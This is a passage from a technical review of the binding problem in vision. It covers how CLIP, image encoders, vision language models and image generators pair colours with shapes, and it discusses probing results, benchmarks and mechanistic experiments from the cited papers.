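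In his reply, *The binding problem lives on* (2012), Jeremy Wolfe accepts that Di Lollo may be right about the feedback and that the brain may not have a separate map for every feature. But he thinks the feedback sounds much like a physical basis for selective attention, which feature integration theory already relied on. Vision would still have limited capacity, and people would still know little about which features belong to which unattended objects.

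Wolfe's argument is stronger on behaviour, because the misbinding rates come from what people report and would be the same if a single brain area handled every feature. Di Lollo's argument does undercut the common inference that, because different brain areas specialise in different features, the brain needs a separate step to bind them.

*Beyond binding from modular to natural vision* (2025) argues against separate modules with evidence from brain recordings, imaging and patients. It adds that features are correlated in natural scenes, so the visual system has less binding to do than the laboratory displays suggest. These correlations explain why nobody expects a blue sun in a yellow sky, but they don't help with coloured letters, since a pink T is as likely as a green one. The paper also cites deep neural networks, which process images successfully without an explicit solution to the binding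 problem. Their success at recognising objects is weak evidence, because most photographs can be labelled correctly from a list of features.

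## How much binding information image encoders hold

Choosing between two captions that contain the same words is a harder test than labelling a photograph. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the captions might be "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". A model that treats each caption as an unordered list of concepts scores 50%.

Researchers have mostly run this test on CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its whole input into a single vector. The match score for an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images to score true pairs higher than mismatched ones.

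*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP on controlled scenes with two objects, and CLIP struggled to match colours to shapes. The test also required CLIP to handle new combinations, so its errors could have had causes other than poor binding. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) used photographs and 28,748 pairs of captions that differ only in which object has which attribute. CLIP chose the correct caption 62% of the time, while two other models, BLIP and X-VLM, reached 88% and 87%.

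Yuksekgonul and colleagues blame the training task. When they shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections, most models still found an image's caption nearly as well. Few other captions contain the same words, so a list of concepts is usually enough to pick the right one. A model can therefore do well in training without learning which attribute belongs to which object.

### Captions that reveal the answer

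One pair in this test is "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". Anyone could choose the right caption without seeing the photograph, so even a score of 88% may partly reflect knowledge of which phrases are plausible. SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, avoids this problem by using wrong captions that are fluent and make sense. Coloured shapes also avoid it, because a blue cube is as plausible as a red one.

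*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses two images for each pair of captions, such as a tree in a shopping cart and a shopping cart in a tree. To get the text score, a model must choose the right caption for both images, so it fails if it always prefers the more plausible caption. The image score requires the right image for both captions, and the group score requires all of these choices to be right. If the four match scores between captions and images came in random order, both true pairs would outrank both false pairs in 4 of the 24 possible orders, so the chance level for the group score is one in six.

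| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

CLIP can fall below chance because it often scores the same image higher whichever caption it gets. But some of the 400 examples test more than binding. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of them require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. Some caption pairs also contain different words, so a model could tell them apart without using word order. CLIP's text score was 81% on a group of 26 examples that includes one such pair, "presenting the watch" and "watching the present".

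### Binding that the comparison loses

A low score on swapped captions could mean that the image vector or the text vector lacks the pairing, or that both contain it in forms that cosine similarity cannot match. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested each encoder separately in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They used CLEVR, which contains computer-generated scenes of simple solids, and PUG:SPARE, which contains rendered animals whose attributes do not depend on their positions. With swapped captions, CLIP scored 56% on CLEVR and 50% on PUG:SPARE.

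They then trained linear probes to name the colour of a particular object, such as the cube, in scenes with two objects. On CLEVR, the probes were 96% accurate on image vectors and 100% on text vectors. The paper compares these results with a chance level of 12%, because there are eight colours. A better baseline for binding is about 50%, which a probe could reach by detecting both colours and guessing which one belongs to the cube. Both results are far above that too.

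Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to report which attributes were present but not which objects had them. Probes on these encoders still scored 66% for images and 85% for text, so the training probably did not remove all the binding information. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis and colleagues found that linear probes could identify objects with 71% accuracy from an image encoder with random weights. A network can therefore preserve some pairings without learning to.

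Another experiment used visual search, with many green spheres and red cubes in each image and one red sphere added to half of the images. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. This is weaker evidence of binding than it seems, because a bag of features with counts could also solve the task. Every cube is red, so the number of red objects minus the number of cubes is 0 without the red sphere and 1 with it. Our two scenes have identical counts, so counting cannot distinguish them.

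If the image and text vectors both contain the pairing of attributes with objects, a suitable transformation might make them comparable. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied each text vector by a matrix before computing the match score. They kept both encoders fixed and trained the matrix using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. Accuracy on held-out scenes rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE.

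The gains on photographs were smaller. A matrix trained on captioned photographs raised CLIP's score on the attribute test of Yuksekgonul and colleagues from 63% to 69%, and its score on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 62% to 74%. Retraining all of CLIP with similar wrong captions did only slightly better, with scores of 71% and 75%. Poor alignment between the two encoders therefore explains part of the failure on photographs, but probably not all of it.

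### Why the two encoders disagree

Uselis and colleagues offer an explanation for the mismatch. On PUG:SPARE, a sum of one vector per object explained 75% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors for two-object scenes, or 84% when each object's vector could depend on its position. Subtracting one object's vector from a scene's vector and adding another's closely matched the vector for the scene with the second object in place of the first.

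A sum of object vectors can preserve binding because "red square" is a single term in it, as in a conjunctive code, but such a code may not extend to new objects. To test this, Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from lists of the objects' attributes. For scenes made entirely of unfamiliar combinations of attributes, the predicted vectors indicated the right attributes with over 80% accuracy once training covered more than 30% of the objects, but for images they indicated the right objects at most 20% of the time. CLIP's vectors for familiar objects are therefore of little use for predicting its vector for a new one, which may be why the vectors from its image and text encoders don't match.

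Models that compare single vectors can avoid this failure. Uselis and colleagues trained new pairs of transformers on artificial scenes described in symbols, then tested them on objects they had never encountered. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share covered in training increased from 30% to 40%. A formula that multiplies attribute vectors described the successful models' scene vectors well. When the researchers fitted the same formula to CLIP, it captured the attributes but almost never the objects.

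### Measuring binding in bits

Accuracy depends on the question and the number of possible answers. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much a representation reduces uncertainty about the objects in a scene. They describe each scene with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code F records which features are present, and the object code O records which combinations of features are present.

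For our two scenes, with features in the order red, blue, square, circle and objects in the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle, the codes are:

- red square and blue circle: F = (1,1,1,1) and O = (1,0,0,1)
- blue square and red circle: F = (1,1,1,1) and O = (0,1,1,0)

If Z is the representation, its binding information is

I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing Z, and H(O|Z) is the uncertainty left after seeing it. If our two scenes are equally likely, H(O) is 1 bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A plain sum of features is (1,1,1,1) for both scenes, so it removes none of the uncertainty and holds 0 bits. A conjunctive code holds the full bit.

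This measure can also give credit for features alone. Suppose each picture shows only one of the four objects, all equally likely. H(O) is then 2 bits, and a plain sum holds both of them because a single object is unambiguous. Huang and colleagues therefore define a second version, which counts only information beyond the features:

I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z)

The subtraction works because the objects in a scene determine its features. For pictures of single objects, the result is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. F is the same in our two scenes, so both versions give the same result.

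Percentages of information are easy to misread as accuracy. Suppose a noisy representation let us tell our two scenes apart with 88.5% accuracy, and with the same confidence each time. It would hold only 0.485 bits, or 48.5% of the binding information.

Nobody can calculate H(O|Z) directly for a real encoder, so Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict the objects. A probe's average loss, in bits, can't be lower than H(O|Z), so subtracting it from H(O) gives a lower bound on the binding information. A better probe might find more. The estimate of binding information beyond features isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound, because it is the difference between two lower bounds.

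### Eighteen objects and one summary token

The main experiment used an artificial dataset called ColorShape, with eight colours and eight shapes. Huang and colleagues built each image by choosing six colours and six shapes, then placing 18 of the 36 possible combinations at random positions without overlap. The 18 objects had to include every chosen colour and shape. For each choice of colours and shapes, about 8 billion sets of objects meet this condition, so knowing the features leaves most of the uncertainty about the objects. In the test images, H(O) was 39.9 bits and H(F) was 7.0 bits.

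They gave these images to DINOv2-Large, an image encoder trained without captions. Like many vision transformers, it has a spatial token for each image patch and a summary token for the whole image. They trained linear probes, quadratic probes and deep networks on the summary token. Quadratic probes can multiply pairs of entries in the activation. For the spatial tokens, they used a probe that learns which patches to attend to for each object, averages their tokens and applies a quadratic probe to the result.

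| Representation | Probe | Binding information found | Found beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Spatial tokens | Attention and quadratic | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The deep network correctly answered about 90% of its yes-or-no questions about individual objects, compared with 72% for always answering no. The attention probe reached about 99%.

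The 0.8% figure understates how much binding information the linear probe found, because Huang and colleagues subtracted the feature information found by a quadratic probe from the object information found by a linear one. The linear object probe found 5.7 bits and the quadratic feature probe found 5.4, which leaves 0.3. Their linear feature probe found only 2.6 bits, and subtracting that instead leaves 3.1 bits, or about 9% of what the features leave unresolved. This is still much less than a quadratic probe finds.

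Even 9% seems hard to reconcile with the 96% accuracy that Koishigarina and colleagues got from linear probes. More crowded scenes may be the main reason. ColorShape has 18 objects that constantly share colours and shapes, and in the CLEVR experiments, the accuracy of linear probes on CLIP's image vectors fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. The difference between CLIP and DINOv2 is unlikely to be the main reason, since Uselis and colleagues also found linear probes highly accurate on DINOv2 with two objects.

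The spatial tokens' high score can be explained more simply by position than by a code for combinations. If a patch contains only a red square, "red" and "square" at that token are enough to identify the object, so position binds the features, as it did in the small fact-retrieving transformer. When an object was in the image, the probe's attention almost always peaked on one of its patches. These results show that DINOv2 keeps the objects' features separate enough to recover. The summary token has to keep them separate within a single vector.

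The original pixels also contain all the binding information, since anyone can see which shape is red, and Huang and colleagues prove that processing inside a model can never add to it. It is therefore more interesting to measure how much a given kind of probe can extract. For the summary token, the best estimate from these experiments is the deep network's 48.5%, but the true figure could be higher.

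### What a quadratic probe can read

Huang and colleagues also tested quadratic probes that share weights. Each probe projects the activation once for a colour and once for a shape, then takes the dot product of the two results. The probes for "red square" and "red circle" use the same projection for red. The shared probes found 15.5 bits, compared with 17.9 for separate probes, which have six times as many parameters.

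This multiplication resembles Smolensky's tensor products, but a quadratic probe does not require a tensor product code. In a full tensor product, "red times square" is already an entry in the vector, so a linear probe can read it. A code with one slot per object fits the gap between linear and quadratic probes better. In the eight-number version of that code, with one half for each slot, our scenes have two possible vectors each, because either object can take either slot:

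- red square and blue circle: (1,0,1,0,0,1,0,1) or (0,1,0,1,1,0,1,0)
- blue square and red circle: (0,1,1,0,1,0,0,1) or (1,0,0,1,0,1,1,0)

The two vectors for each scene add up to (1,1,1,1,1,1,1,1), so any linear probe gives the two scenes the same average score and cannot classify all four vectors correctly. A quadratic probe can multiply red by square within each slot and add the results, which gives 1 for both versions of the red square and blue circle and 0 for both versions of the other scene. This example shows that slots are compatible with the results, but the experiments do not establish which code DINOv2 uses.

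A sparse autoencoder could also succeed where a linear probe fails, because its latents have a threshold. In the slot example, the latents could be

ReLU(red₁ + square₁ − 1) and ReLU(red₂ + square₂ − 1)

where the subscripts are the slots. One of them fires if there is a red square, and neither fires if the square is blue. Each latent adds features instead of multiplying them, but the threshold makes it respond only to the combination. An SAE might not learn these latents, though, and could instead learn one for each feature in each slot. The linear result therefore doesn't show that an SAE on the summary token must miss the pairings, nor does the quadratic result show that it would find them.

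### Hidden objects and ordinary photographs

Binding is harder when objects partly hide one another. Huang and colleagues generated CLEVR scenes from five camera heights, and objects overlapped less as the camera rose. For these tests they joined DINOv2's summary token to the average of its spatial tokens. The share of binding information they found beyond features rose steadily from 45.0% at the lowest camera to 58.7% at the highest.

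The table below shows the shares beyond features for the same kind of combined vector on other datasets. ColorShape here has seven colours and seven shapes. The last two columns are for photographs from Visual Genome, one with colours as the attributes and the other with the most common attributes of any kind. The two CLIP versions take images 224 and 336 pixels wide.

| Encoder | ColorShape | CLEVR | Photographs, colours | Photographs, common attributes |
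|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| CLIP, 224 pixels | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

CLIP did better than DINOv2 in three of the four columns, despite its reputation as a bag of words. Higher resolution helped in all four, though hardly at all on CLEVR. The percentages are rougher for the photographs because Huang and colleagues had to estimate the uncertainty about the objects, and assumed that each object appears independently. Real objects tend to appear together, so a probe could reduce its loss by learning which ones do, and some of that reduction would count as binding information.

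### Information that goes unused

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not use the pairings a probe finds, and CLIP is a clear example. A linear probe can nearly always identify the colour of the cube from CLIP's image vector, but CLIP does barely better than guessing when it compares the image with the two captions.

The choice of representation matters for the same reason. CLIP's training compares one vector per image with one vector per caption, so binding in the spatial tokens can affect the match score only through the image vector. Many vision language models instead pass all the spatial tokens to a language model. The 94.1% that Huang and colleagues found in DINOv2's spatial tokens suggests that an encoder can supply such a model with nearly all the pairings, but the language model still has to learn to extract them.

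## Vision language models describing scenes with several objects

A vision language model (VLM) describes pictures or answers questions about them, using the spatial tokens from an image encoder. Huang and colleagues found that those tokens can hold nearly all the pairings of colour and shape. But the leading VLMs of 2024 still made many mistakes when a picture had more than a handful of objects.

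In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) proposed that the cause was binding. They tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on search, counting, scene description and visual analogy. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores only describe models from 2024.

### Search and counting in 2024

The search tasks followed Treisman and Gelade's designs and tested whether the model could detect a target among distractors. The target was a green circle among red circles in the feature version, and a green L among red Ls and green Ts in the conjunction version. Each picture had 4 to 50 distractors, and half contained the target.

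All four models were perfect at the feature search, however many distractors there were. In the conjunction search, they were about 90% accurate with five objects and did much worse as the number grew, even though the prompt gave them a chance to go through the letters one by one by telling them to describe each shape before answering.

In the counting task, the models were accurate with up to five objects, but their accuracy fell sharply from six onwards. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between objects that share features. However, the result is weak evidence of misbinding, because swapping colours or shapes among 12 red squares would change nothing. A model could still miscount the squares by losing track of which ones it had already counted.

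### Feature triplets

The scene description task is a better test of binding. The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in pictures of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 solid ones. Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of interference by counting feature triplets. A triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. These two scenes both have four objects:

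- red square, blue circle, green star, yellow heart: no triplets
- red square, red circle, blue square, green star: one triplet

The first three objects in the lower scene form the triplet, because two of them are red and two are square. A model that mixes up their colors and shapes might report a blue circle. As predicted, the models made more errors in scenes with more triplets, and also in scenes with more objects.

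Models do worse on triplets even though triplets leave fewer pairings open. Three objects with different colours and shapes allow six pairings, while two reds, a blue, two squares and a circle allow only two. A model that kept only a list of features should therefore do better on triplets. Triplets cause trouble for a model that uses one feature to find an object and then reads off the other, because "the square" picks out one object in the upper scene but both a red one and a blue one in the lower scene. The result suggests that models confuse partly matching objects, not that they lose the pairings completely.

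Campbell and colleagues varied the number of triplets by varying how many colours and shapes they used, so scenes with many triplets also had more objects that looked alike. Their error score was the number of edits needed to correct the model's list, which counts missing and invented objects as well as misbindings. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting an error as a misbinding only if the wrong answer matches another object of the same kind in the picture. Some guesses will match such an object by chance, so this rule needs the same correction for guessing as experiments on people. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) likewise separates misbinding from reports of absent objects, which a model can make even if it binds correctly.

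In the visual analogy task, the models saw a pair of objects and had to choose which of two other pairs had the same relations, such as "same shape, different colour". The pairs appeared either together in one picture or in three separate pictures. Separating them raised GPT-4v's score from 91% to 99%, and its score for listing every object's features from 85% to 100%. We would expect this if objects in the same picture interfere with each other. But Gemini Ultra 1.5 listed all the features perfectly in both conditions and still scored only 56% and 60% on the analogies, so something other than this interference caused its errors.

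### Do these errors imply a compositional code?

Campbell and colleagues argue that VLMs' binding failures are a sign of compositional representations. A conjunctive code represents each combination of features separately, so a red square and a red circle should not interfere. They infer that VLMs that misbind must reuse the same representation of "red" for both objects, perhaps because varied training data forced the models to generalise.

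This only follows if conjunctive codes never misbind, but dense ones can.

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B one coloured letter at a time and measured how similar its activations were for each pair of the 16 combinations of colour and letter. In a compositional code, a red T should be somewhat similar to a red L and to a green T, while in a conjunctive code it should be no more similar to them than to a green L. The measured similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The lower figure is not evidence of a partly conjunctive code, because a perfectly compositional code would also have a correlation of 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern if the compositional pattern gives 1 to identical objects, 0.5 to objects that share one feature and 0 to the rest.

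The compositional pattern also fitted better in LLaVA-1.5 (0.83 against 0.56) and Gemma-3-12B (0.62 against 0.46). This evidence is more convincing than the inference from errors, but it comes from pictures of single objects, so it cannot show how a model combines several.

### Newer models

Vision-language models have become much better at visual search. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models in June 2026 whether a display contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. The table shows their accuracy with 32 letters, where guessing gives 50%.

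| Model | Accuracy, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended thinking | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Each figure comes from only 50 displays, so 98% means one mistake. The gap between the older and newer models is far too large to be due to chance. Written reasoning doesn't fully explain the gap. GPT-5.5 wrote about five more reasoning tokens for each extra letter when the target was present, but Opus 4.8 typically wrote about five tokens in total, and Sonnet 4.6 got 90% without any.

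Counting remains harder. Wick's two strongest models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, counted Ts among Ls with 97% and 99% accuracy, but there were never more than four Ts, and models from 2024 could already count to five. In *Give the Model a Finger* (October 2026), models counted between 8 and 80 objects in photographs. Exact accuracy ranged from 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 52% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and even the strongest models were only about 20% accurate with more than 60 objects. On an easier set of photographs with fewer objects, scores ranged from 62% to 92%.

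The effect of variety on counting is unclear. Variety made counting easier in Campbell and colleagues' 2024 experiment, but *SITUATE* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Guo and colleagues in which all models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did poorly at counting up to 20 when a picture mixed several shapes. The best model scored 60%.

None of these studies repeats the scene description task with triplets, and finding one red T is easier than describing 15 objects correctly. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) comes closer with a multiple-choice test in which several attributes must all belong to the same object among many similar ones.

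### Positions as indices

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how a VLM keeps each object's features together when it succeeds. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B a picture and a caption that described every object but one, and the model had to describe the remaining object. If the picture has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption begins "This is an image with a red square and a", the model should continue with "blue".

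They found three stages:

1. Around layers 15–17, the words "red square" in the caption pick up the position of the red square in the picture.
2. In layers 18–21, the last word of the caption receives the position of the object that the caption has not yet described, here "right".
3. In layers 21–27, the model uses "right" to find the correct image patches and retrieve their features.

Assouel and colleagues call these position markers position IDs. Like the binding IDs in text, they do not depend on the object they mark, so the index for "right" is the same for a blue circle and a green star.

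To test the second stage, the researchers ran the model on a picture in which the two objects had swapped places, so that the undescribed blue circle was on the left. They copied the outputs of individual attention heads at the last word from this run into the original one. Copying a head that carries "blue" should leave the answer unchanged, while copying one that carries "left" should change it to "red", the colour of the object on the left of the original picture, even though the caption has already mentioned the red square. Heads in layers 18–21 pushed the answer towards "red". In another test, the researchers replaced the blue circle with an object of a different colour in the same place. Copying heads from that run, mostly in layers 21–27, pushed the answer towards the new colour.

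A further experiment changed the positions without changing the objects. When an attention head looks for something in the picture, it compares a query vector with a key vector at each patch. Assouel and colleagues measured the average difference D between the keys at two positions A and B, over many pictures, and then set

key at A → key at A + D

key at B → key at B − D

This should make the object at A appear to be at B, and vice versa. When the researchers asked for the colour of the shape at A, the model named the colour of the object at B. The swap worked in 93–99% of cases when they applied it from layer 21 onwards, but far less often when they applied it to all layers or only to earlier ones. The design closely follows Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of binding IDs.

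The indices also have an order. Given an open-ended prompt and four objects in a 2×2 grid, the model always described the objects from left to right and top to bottom. Swapping an object's position ID with that of the first position made the model describe that object first every time.

### When the indices fail

Assouel and colleagues then compared pictures in which objects shared features with pictures in which they mostly did not. Each picture had nine objects in a 3×3 grid. The objects were either every combination of three colours and three shapes, or had nine colours and nine shapes between them. Position IDs were weaker when the objects shared features.

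The researchers tried to repair these errors by replacing the layer 18 activation at the last word with an average activation from pictures with distinct objects. They chose the average for the missing object's position.

| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4×4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The repair closed about half of the gap. The drop is more striking than it looks, because the pictures with shared features always contained every combination, so the model could in principle have inferred the missing object from the caption alone.

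The paper concludes that failures of the position IDs directly cause binding errors. The repair does not quite show this, because giving the model the correct position would help with any error that arises before layer 18, including a failure to recognise which objects the caption had described. The scores also do not separate misbindings from other wrong answers. A more specific test would check whether the position ID on each failed trial pointed to the object whose features the model wrongly gave.

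### Where the position signal comes from

Assouel and colleagues studied one model and did not establish where its position IDs come from. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studied five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families, using pictures of three objects in a row or column. It traced most of the signal to the image encoder.

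Researchers trained linear probes to read an object's place in the row from its image tokens, then applied the probes to the background. The background tokens also indicated position, in strips lined up with the objects. When the researchers swapped only the tokens of the left and right squares with those from another picture, the model's answer did not reliably change. When they swapped the surrounding strips too, the model switched its answer to the square on the other side.

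The language model can partly rebuild missing position information. Cui and colleagues removed this information by replacing each square's tokens with those of a single square in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. After this replacement, exchanging the squares' tokens alone changed the answer, but only in layers 11–20, which suggests that the language model builds its own position markers in those layers.

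If a weak position signal causes errors, strengthening it should correct some of them. The researchers added the probes' directions to every image token while models answered questions about photographs, such as whether one object was to the left of another. This raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 60% to 82% and Gemma-3-4B's from 53% to 72%. Adding random directions raised accuracy to 65% and 57%, respectively. The gains from the probes' directions are inflated because the researchers chose the strength of the change separately for each question, but accuracy still improved when they chose it using other examples. The questions were about where objects were, so the experiment does not show that a stronger signal would keep colours matched to the right shapes.

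Position markers may be common to all VLMs of this kind. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives an informal proof that they arise in any VLM that uses positional encodings, the vectors that encode each patch's position. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) extracted similar markers from LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral-12B, and markers extracted with shuffled labels worked much worse.

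### Learning to point

If objects interfere when a model processes them together, it might help to process them one at a time. The Molmo models do this by "pointing". When asked to count the people in a photograph, Molmo writes the x and y coordinates of each person before giving the total. Haputhanthri and colleagues investigated whether this text reflects a real search inside the model, because training doesn't directly control where the model attends.

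As Molmo-7B wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention concentrated on the matching object, most closely in layer 19. When researchers replaced the attention map for one object with the map for another, the model tended to write the other object's coordinates. This effect also peaked in layer 19, where the researchers identified a few "search heads" responsible for it. Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads, and disabling even a few of them greatly reduced its accuracy, while disabling random heads did not.

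Replacing the attention map with that of an object later in the sequence made the model continue from that object and skip the ones in between. When the replacement map came from an object it had already counted, the model went on to the next uncounted object rather than starting again from there. The model must therefore keep some record of where it has already attended, separate from where it is currently attending.

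Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to point to objects by writing their coordinates. For search, they trained two versions on 2,000 pictures, each with 50 letters and at most one target. The direct version learned to give only the answer, while the pointing version learned to write each letter's coordinates, shape and colour until it found the target, and then answer. Both were almost perfect on new pictures with one target, even though its combination of colour and letter had never been a target in training. When the pictures contained more targets, which should make the search easier, only the pointing version still did well, so the direct version had apparently learned something other than how to look for the target.

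In the counting tests, both models trained on pictures with up to ten objects. On larger numbers, the direct model's accuracy fell to 0%, while the pointing model generalised well up to 15. But the direct model had never had to answer "11" or more in training, so it could fail even if it bound and tracked every object correctly. The pointing model can get the number from its own list. On photographs, the pointing model again generalised better, but both models struggled even with the numbers they had trained on.

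The pointing model also received far more information in training, since every example gave the position, colour and shape of many objects instead of a single answer. The researchers partly controlled for this by training other versions. One wrote the same descriptions with dots in place of coordinates, another wrote each description before its coordinates, and a third wrote only a row of dots. Writing the coordinates immediately before each description worked best, so neither the descriptions nor the extra tokens explain the whole gain. The untrained model's counting accuracy was extremely low when it was asked to point.

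After training, the model paid less attention to letters that shared a feature with the target. This is consistent with pointing reducing interference. However, the paper's claim that pointing "eliminates binding errors" is too strong, because the main tests measure whether the final answer is right, not which errors remain. The method also needs correct coordinates for every training picture. Haputhanthri and colleagues generated these automatically for their artificial scenes, but acknowledge that this is unlikely to be feasible for a broad range of tasks.

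*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) found that vision language models use largely different attention heads to locate an object and to judge how two objects are arranged. Training a model to locate objects by pointing to them might therefore not improve its judgement of their arrangement.

*Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) changed the images instead of training the models, adding visual structure to search displays with 20 to 50 objects. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.48 to 0.73 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.34 to 0.66, on a measure where always answering "no" scores zero. Llama 4 barely improved, from 0.00 to 0.02.

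### Resolution, patches, training and counting

Some of these failures may have causes other than binding, the simplest being that the models cannot see small shapes clearly. Campbell and colleagues' search tasks do not rule this out, because their feature search only required detecting a colour, which is possible even in a blurred picture, while their conjunction search required telling an L from a T.

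In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o which quarter of a picture contained a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s. When the target had its own colour, accuracy averaged 85% regardless of the number of distractors. When all the digits were the same colour, accuracy fell as distractors were added, with a correlation of −0.27. When only the combination of colour and digit identified the target, such as a red 2 among red 5s and blue 2s, the correlation was −0.24.

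Adding colour to the task therefore did not make the decline steeper. When all the digits are one colour, GPT-4o cannot assign a colour to the wrong digit, so its trouble with crowded displays could occur without misbinding of colour and shape. Poor resolution is a plausible cause, because the displays held up to 100 digits in 400×400 pixels, which leaves 40×40 pixels for each digit in the fullest displays. Binding could still be involved in another way, because a 2 and a 5 consist of similar strokes in different arrangements.

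Wick tested resolution directly by blurring the displays. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found the target at every level of blur, and GPT-5.5 used at least as many reasoning tokens on sharp letters as on slightly blurred ones. Making out small letters therefore does not account for most of the reasoning tokens GPT-5.5 uses on a crowded display. Opus 4.8 used too few tokens to support the same conclusion. The experiment did not include GPT-4o, so it cannot explain why GPT-4o failed.

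The best evidence against resolution as a full explanation comes from experiments that vary whether objects share features. Assouel and colleagues found that accuracy in 4×4 grids was 79% with distinct objects and 59% with shared features, although the objects were the same size in both. Each object filled its own block of four patches, so no patch could mix features from two objects. They also enlarged the picture along with the grid, so the objects did not shrink as their number grew.

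Weak counting also cannot explain all of the models' failures, because they did badly at finding a green L and naming the colour of a particular shape, which do not require counting. Counting errors are also ambiguous. *Give the Model a Finger* found that models mostly counted too few objects once the number exceeded their limit. It also tracked whether they skipped objects, marked them twice or marked things that were not there. A model can make all of these errors while giving every object it notices the right colour and shape.

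Some errors occur even when the task depends on a single feature rather than a combination. Wick showed Opus 4.8 displays of vertical bars and asked whether any bar was tilted. The model answered correctly for only 51 of 100 displays without a tilted bar.

Training data is the hardest explanation to separate from binding. Burden and colleagues trained GPT-4o on up to 1,000 examples of finding a 2 or a 5 among digits of one colour, with at most 49 distractors. Its accuracy improved substantially, even with 50 to 99 distractors, though it still declined in crowded displays. Lack of training on the task was therefore part of the problem, and training on answers alone can generalise to some extent. Haputhanthri and colleagues' direct model generalised much less well, but they tested it on different changes, such as adding more targets.

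*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) argues that VLMs have a fundamental difficulty with examining a picture step by step, not just a gap in their training. It found that models did worst on the tasks that take people longest, across different architectures and prompts. *Give the Model a Finger* supports the importance of extra steps in at least one newer model, GPT-5 mini, which could reliably count up to seven objects with reasoning but only two without it. But Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning, was right 90% of the time when searching among 32 letters, where GPT-4o could only guess. Developers have since overcome much of what limited the models of 2024 on simple searches, but they have not published enough about how they trained the newer models to show how.

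## Image generators that give an attribute to the wrong subject

A text-to-image generator has to turn the pairings in a sentence into a picture. Given the prompt "a red square and a blue circle", it can go wrong in several ways:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | A red square and no circle |
| Attribute swap | A blue square and a red circle |
| Leakage | A red square and a red circle |
| Blending | A purple square and a purple circle |
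| Wrong attribute | A red square and a green circle |

Swaps, leakage and blending are misbindings, unlike omissions and wrong attributes, because they put a requested colour on the wrong object. A fair count of swaps also needs the same correction for guessing that is used in experiments on people.

### Why one score is not enough

Many benchmarks give each picture a single score for how well it matches the prompt. If that score is the share of requested pairs that the picture gets right, the omission, the leakage and the green circle all score 0.5, and the swap and the blend score 0. An average of 0.5 over many pictures could also mean that half are perfect and half are swaps.

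CLIPScore is even less suitable because it is based on CLIP's match score and so has CLIP's weakness with word order. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *WeGenBench* that the score stays high when a generator swaps the colours of two subjects, because the picture still contains everything the prompt mentions.

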